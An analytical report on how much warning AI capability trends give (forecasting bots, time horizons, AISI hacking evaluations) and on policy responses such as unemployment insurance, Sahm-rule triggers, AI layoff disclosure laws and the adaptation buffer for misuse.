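AI has also recently learned to forecast. Wilson compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

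| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These figures come from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The bots caught up about a year and a half after the first season listed, but for most of that time they seemed to be falling further behind. Extending the trend in mid-2025 would have wrongly predicted that the gap would keep growing.

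Opinions at the time varied widely. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a podcast on which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen was much closer. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on its own test. De Neufville, himself a forecaster, had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete.

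Professional forecasters still have some time before bots catch up, because most bots are much worse than the best ones. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about what the best ten bots had scored two years earlier. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

### Which signs came first

Partial credit for completed steps would have given useful warning that agents were getting closer to finishing The Last Ones, a 32-step attack. If every step is equally hard and an attack ends at the first failure, an agent that completes 10 steps on average finishes the whole attack about 6% of the time. One that averages 22 steps, about what The Decoder reports for Mythos Preview, finishes 46% of the time. The agent has to cut its error rate from 8.6% to 2.4% a step to get from the first level to the second, which takes between six and seven months if errors halve every 3.6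 months. A tester who counted only finished attacks would have seen almost no successes at the start of that period.

Irregular's tests on real software and hardware showed a similar sign. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got into Zero Energy, solved 14–17% of the challenges at each of three difficulty levels, while GPT-6 Astra solved 30–63%. Neither model solved any at the highest level, above these three, so there is currently no partial success to track there.

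Larger budgets can reveal an ability earlier still, by about 13 months in AISI's hacking tests.

Other tasks gave little or no warning. MATH scores were flat until Minerva. No model had solved Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, when The Decoder wrote about it in May 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both got stuck in the office network that leads to the controls. Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Counting model releases wouldn't have helped predict this, because the newer version was an update to an existing model.

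### Why the public hears late

Developers and testers usually know about an ability before anyone else does. METR had observed Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September 2026, while the model was unreleased, and published its summary (METR 2026) nearly seven weeks later, on 9 November. That delay is more than half the time between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Publication can also come after release. AISI published the Zero Energy result at least two months after GPT-6 Astra came out.

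If the overall trend stays the same, more frequent releases make each new model a smaller step and give people more chances to see an ability developing, so they don't by themselves shorten the warning. They do harm if testing takes as long as before, because the results are then published when the model is about to be replaced.

Tests also become too easy to measure the most capable models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged the advance to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. AISI has only six hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

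It did so with AISI's standard limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this limit low to compare models over time, and acknowledges that it understates what they can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The low limit therefore keeps an old test usable but delays public evidence of new abilities.

Harder tests also take time to build. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, long enough for horizons to grow 2.6-fold at the recent pace. A test aimed at the limit of today's models will therefore be too easy by the time it is finished.

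### How much notice a trend gives

Someone in 2025 who ignored the panels and extrapolated the existing trend would have expected AI to do week-long software tasks within a few years. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. At the doubling time of 207 days that Kwa and colleagues had published that spring, the horizon would reach 40 hours in December 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached about that level in September 2026, 15 months before the projected date.

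The forecast was wrong because progress sped up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, which cut the expected wait for an ability four doublings away from 32 months to about 19. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too.

Forecasters also had good reason to expect a slowdown. Nearly three of the five doublings from GPT-4 to GPT-5 fell in the easy stretch below 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian identified, so later doublings should have been harder to achieve, but they came faster.

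The trend predicts test results better than it predicts employment. Even the leading models fell short in Hong's trial, so people whose work resembles those tasks have longer before automation than the horizon alone implies. The trend is also an average, so it doesn't show which tasks will be automated first. A bookkeeper who followed it from 2025 could have expected agents to manage day-long tasks by late 2026, but wouldn't have known whether reconciling accounts would be one of them.

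## Policy under short and long notice

Governments can be fairly sure that AI will take over a lot of office work, but they don't know which occupations it will affect first, or when. Some policies, such as retraining schemes, depend on knowing this, because their designers have to decide what to teach, and to whom, years before finding out whether they chose correctly. Unemployment benefits don't need a forecast, because people claim them after they lose a job.

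| Policy | Time to set up | Time to help someone who loses a job | Cost if automation is gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Years, for courses and teachers | Months to years | Most of the full cost |
| Wage insurance | A new law, ideally after a trial | Weeks after starting a new job | Small, because few people claim |
| Higher regular unemployment benefits | A new law, then a year or so for states to adapt | Weeks | Higher spending every year |
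| Longer benefits that start at a set trigger | The same | No delay if the trigger works | Almost nothing, except for false alarms |

### Retraining and income support

Retraining schemes pay for courses and sometimes for living costs while people study. AI can easily become able to do the work a course teaches before the course ends. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will be able to do software tasks about three times as long as they can now by the end of a six-month course starting today, and about a hundred times as long by the end of a two-year course. Short courses are therefore less risky, but a government can offer them at short notice only if the colleges and teachers are already in place.

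American policymakers failed to retrain or compensate workers effectively when robots and foreign trade took their jobs, according to *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The telephone operators who lost their jobs to mechanical switches were still worse off ten years later, even though office work was growing.

In most of the United States, unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage for up to 26 weeks. The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a draft Senate bill by Democrat Ron Wyden and three colleagues, would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks. It would also set the weekly benefit at 75% or more of the person's average weekly earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. Someone who earned $1,000 a week in a state where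 the average is $1,200 would get at least $750 a week, or $19,500 over 26 weeks.

Those minimums would cost money every year, whatever AI does, but they would also help people who lose their jobs for other reasons. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* makes this argument for a stronger safety net.

Unemployment insurance has two gaps. Benefits depend on past earnings, so people who have never been hired get nothing. This matters because the clearest sign of AI in employment data so far is that firms are hiring fewer young people. Wyden's draft would add a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the normal system, such as gig workers. Benefits also run out long before people who lose their careers can rebuild them. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that widespread job losses would require other policies as well.

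Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job with lower pay. Suppose a clerk on $60,000 a year loses the job and finds another at $40,000. A scheme that covers half the loss for two years would pay $20,000 in total. The clerk has a reason to take the new job quickly, and the government pays nothing to people who find equally well-paid work. The scheme doesn't help people who can't find work, so it suits a change in which AI lowers the value of a skill while other jobs remain.

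Tawil recommends that governments design and pilot wage insurance and applied training now. Payments can start within weeks once a scheme exists, but a pilot that begins in 2027 and pays people for two years won't have full results before 2029. A government that wants evidence before it needs the policy therefore has to start early.

### How one trigger would work

An automatic trigger lets a legislature agree on aid while unemployment is low, and then starts the aid without another vote. The best-known candidate comes from the economist Claudia Sahm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger*, she devised it to decide when the government should start stimulus spending. FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, a page run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, defines it in a way that we can write as

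S = U − U_min, with an alarm when S ≥ 0.5

where U is the average national unemployment rate over the latest three months and U_min is the lowest such average in the previous twelve months.

The U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), an earlier bill by Wyden and six other senators, would use nearly the same rule to start 13 extra weeks of benefits. It would also provide those 13 weeks whenever average unemployment reached 5.5%, rising to 26 weeks at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%.

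The government publishes each month's unemployment rate early in the following month. The table shows when the two triggers would respond if unemployment started from a steady 4%.

| How unemployment rises | Sahm-type trigger | 5.5% trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One point at once, then steady | Early in month 3 | Never |
| 0.1 points a month | Early in month 7 | Early in month 17 |
| 0.04 points a month | Never | Early in month 40 |

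The delay is harmless in a sudden shock. Someone who loses a job in the first month still has regular benefits until about the sixth, so the extra weeks of benefits arrive in time. A slow rise is harder to detect. If unemployment rises by 0.04 points a month, it rises by only 0.48 points a year. The Sahm-type trigger requires half a point, so it stays off even if the rise continues for a decade. Unemployment does eventually reach the fixed threshold, but only after more than three years.

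Both triggers also miss the sudden loss of a single occupation, because half a percentage point of the American labour force is about 850,000 people. A government could instead watch each occupation separately, but it would get many more false alarms. If a trigger went off by chance in 1% of 800 occupations each month, it would produce eight false alarms a month.

The national Sahm rule has raised one false alarm since 2022. In July 2024 the three-month average unemployment rate reached 4.13%, 0.53 points above its low of 3.60%, according to DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained*. The figures came out on 2 August, and *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reports that Sahm herself thought this time might be different. By April 2026 the body that dates American recessions had declared none for 2024 or 2025. The rule was also triggered without a recession in November 1976,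 but it had been triggered by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960.

A lower threshold would give earlier warning but more false alarms. At 0.4 points, the rule would have gone off a month earlier in 2024, when the reading for June was 0.43. At 0.25, it would have been on in March 2024 and also in February 2026, when the reading was 0.27, according to FRED. The reading then fell to 0.07 by June, and by November unemployment was 4.03%, its lowest since January 2025 (Berger, 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms, but Employ America, a research group, points out that rules built to avoid them inevitably fail to go off in some periods when a recession is possible or has already begun.

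A false alarm isn't very expensive, because only people who are still out of work collect the money. Suppose 150,000 people a month use up their regular benefits, and each draws $400 a week for ten extra weeks. The extra benefits would cost $600 million a month, or $1.8 billion over 13 weeks, the minimum length of an extended period under the Senate's 2025 bill. But the bill would keep the Sahm-type trigger on until average unemployment had fallen for at least two months in a row. If unemployment rose a little and then stayed level, as it might after a false alarm, the extra benefits could continue for much longer.

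### Finding out which jobs AI has taken

National unemployment figures also can't show whether AI is causing job losses, so several American states now ask employers whether it is. They have built on existing laws that require firms to give notice of large layoffs, generally at least 60 days ahead.

New York's labour department changed its layoff notice form in 2025 to require firms to disclose whether a layoff is related to AI. In the year since, no firm has cited AI, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Yet American employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas. That was 2.6 times as many as a year earlier.

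Neither figure is reliable. A firm may want to tell investors that AI made its staff unnecessary, but not want to tell a state regulator. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that firms need clear guidance on what counts and on whether they have to answer. Even honest firms have difficulty counting. If AI lets eight people do the work of ten while sales are falling, the manager who dismisses two of them may not know which cause to report.

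California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law in September that will require firms to say when AI is responsible for mass layoffs. The law takes effect in July 2027, ten months after he signed it, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. A Connecticut law that took effect in October also requires layoff notices to say whether the cuts are connected to AI.

New York's legislature went further in June, when both houses passed a bill that would make businesses with more than 50 employees report every year on how AI affects their hiring and practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) describes a later campaign to persuade Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it.

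The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, would collect more useful information than layoff notices do. Listed companies and federal agencies would report how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many empty posts they had decided not to fill. The last number matters most at present because layoff notices can't show a fall in hiring.

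The data would be slow, though. Employers would report within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and the government would publish the results within 60. A layoff on 1 January might not appear until the end of May, more than one model generation later. The bill also sets no penalty for employers that don't report.

Hawley and Warner introduced the bill in November 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. In July another bipartisan pair of senators was pressing for better data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). None of these proposals had become federal law by early December. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

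### Who would pay, and who would qualify

Most of the recent bills in Congress aim to help workers rather than collect data, and CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many would create training programmes. Lawmakers are therefore putting much of their effort into training, the policy that needs the most notice.

Under Wyden's draft bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. Reaching that rate from November's would take roughly 7.6 million more unemployed people, so this part of the bill insures against a very large shock. A separate programme, Transition Wages, would give people displaced by technology up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain.

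Transition Wages would help people in a single shrinking occupation even if national unemployment stayed low, but somebody would have to decide whether technology caused each job loss. New York's experience suggests that employers won't disclose this, and a worker whose firm stopped replacing people who left may have no evidence. Regular unemployment insurance avoids most of this problem because claimants don't have to show that AI was the cause.

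Two proposals would tax the industry. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes a plan to tax data-centre operators to fund help for workers, and to end several of the operators' tax breaks. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects statements supporting a bill to create an "AI Horizon Fund", financed by a tax on large technology companies. One supporter, the former White House official Jason Goldman, says he saw internet policy arrive years after the consequences.

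An advantage of this kind of levy over general taxes is that the fund could grow before many people need it, because companies build data centres before AI takes over the work. If automation turned out gradual, the money would still be there, but the industry would have paid for a smaller problem than expected.

Blake notes that Wyden's draft is unlikely to advance in a committee that Republicans control. Meanwhile, the administration has proposed stricter conditions for existing benefits. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule from November, would require claimants to complete at least five job-search activities a week or meet an equivalent standard. That may help when similar jobs are available elsewhere, but workers whose occupation is disappearing everywhere may need the time to learn something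 else.

### Dangerous abilities and the adaptation buffer

Governments have to prepare for other people using AI for hacking or biological weapons. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that as the number of developers grows, it becomes harder to control which systems exist and how they spread, so society also has to reduce the harm that a given ability can do.

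In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time available to prepare between an ability's first appearance in the leading models and its cheap, wide availability. With a clear forecast, preparation can start earlier. The buffer exists because training the best model in the world gets more expensive each year, while matching a fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government can therefore watch the few leading developers and prepare for what everyone will have later.

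Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of an ability, for example by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can get better at forecasting which abilities are coming. She opposes trying to stop the spread permanently, because the equipment needed for a given ability keeps shrinking and inspectors would eventually have to watch gaming computers as well as data centres.

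She suggests, for example, using the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power and water companies improve their security. A government could order masks within weeks, but a universal flu vaccine or an overhaul of old control systems would take years.

Defenders have less time to prepare if inference is already cheap when an AI first succeeds at an attack. Suppose the first successful break-in to a hardened network costs $1 million in computing, attackers can afford $1,000, and the price halves every three months. Attackers would have to wait about two and a half years, and defenders could track the price as it fell. GPT-6 Astra's break-ins to AISI's Zero Energy network typically cost $429 from the start, so the price would have delayed almost no attackers.

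Access is then the only obstacle. AISI estimates that attackers may have to wait four to seven months for an open-weight model, but someone who steals the original model or gets around its safeguards can use the ability at once. In the expensive case, they would still need $1 million for each break-in.

Tests with large budgets also give less warning when runs are cheap. If an ability needs a $1 million run today, a government laboratory can find it long before criminals can use it. If the run costs $60, anyone with access to the model can already use the ability when the laboratory finds it, so prompt publication matters more. AISI's delay of at least two months over Zero Energy would use up at least half of a four-month buffer, or 29% of a seven-month one.

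Defenders benefit from low prices too. A hospital that could never pay $1 million to test its network might well pay a few hundred dollars. But finding a weakness helps only if somebody can fix it, and a hospital may not be able to replace an old scanner or shut down its records system for repairs. The low price therefore helps most where defenders can install fixes automatically.

Toner admits the buffer may be too short. New techniques might suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. She says she doesn't like our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil.

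### Whether governments still have time

The most hopeful argument about jobs comes from the MIT study of text tasks, in which Mertens and colleagues write that governments "still have a window to build institutions" that can respond to disruption. Their best reason is that AI has been improving over years, across thousands of tasks, at a rate officials can measure. The failure rate of leading models halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens says the study's success rates don't show what share of tasks firms can or should automate today, because the models received all the information they needed.

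The same result makes retraining less useful. If AI is getting better at almost every kind of text work, a displaced insurance clerk gains little by training for another office job. Mertens and colleagues call the pattern a double-edged sword for this reason, and say institutions must deal with gradual change across many tasks as well as sudden displacement in a few. AI is also improving much faster at software work than at the text tasks in their study, so programmers may have less time to adjust than other office workers.

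The best reason to prepare now is that passing a law and putting it into effect can take longer than the warning time. California's reporting rule takes effect ten months after the governor's signature, and the Hawley–Warner bill has spent thirteen months in Congress without becoming law. The warning times for AISI's simulated attacks were eight months or less. Job losses will probably come with more notice, since firms have to reorganise. But a legislature that waits for unemployment to rise may well pass a law only after the people it wanted to help have used up their benefits.

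Uncertainty about the pace of automation is no excuse for inaction, according to Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026). Tawil describes three views in the debate: AI will replace much white-collar work within about a decade, it will bring gradual change over several decades, or it will create more jobs than it eliminates. He recommends better data and pilot schemes because they would be useful in all three cases.

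Governments can still prepare for the wrong problem. According to Roll Call, experts think the biggest change may be in the tasks people do at work, rather than mass unemployment. Longer unemployment benefits would do little for someone who keeps a job but earns less, and a large training programme could teach skills that AI soon acquires. The case for acting now is therefore stronger for automatic benefits and small trials, which cost little if nobody needs them, than for expensive schemes that depend on a particular forecast.

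Even on the MIT figures, policymakers would have little time to prepare. Leading models failed about 30% of 90-minute text tasks in late 2025, and at the measured rate of improvement that would fall to 15% by early 2028. Even if Congress passed Wyden's draft bill immediately, states would have until January 2028 to adopt its new minimum benefits.
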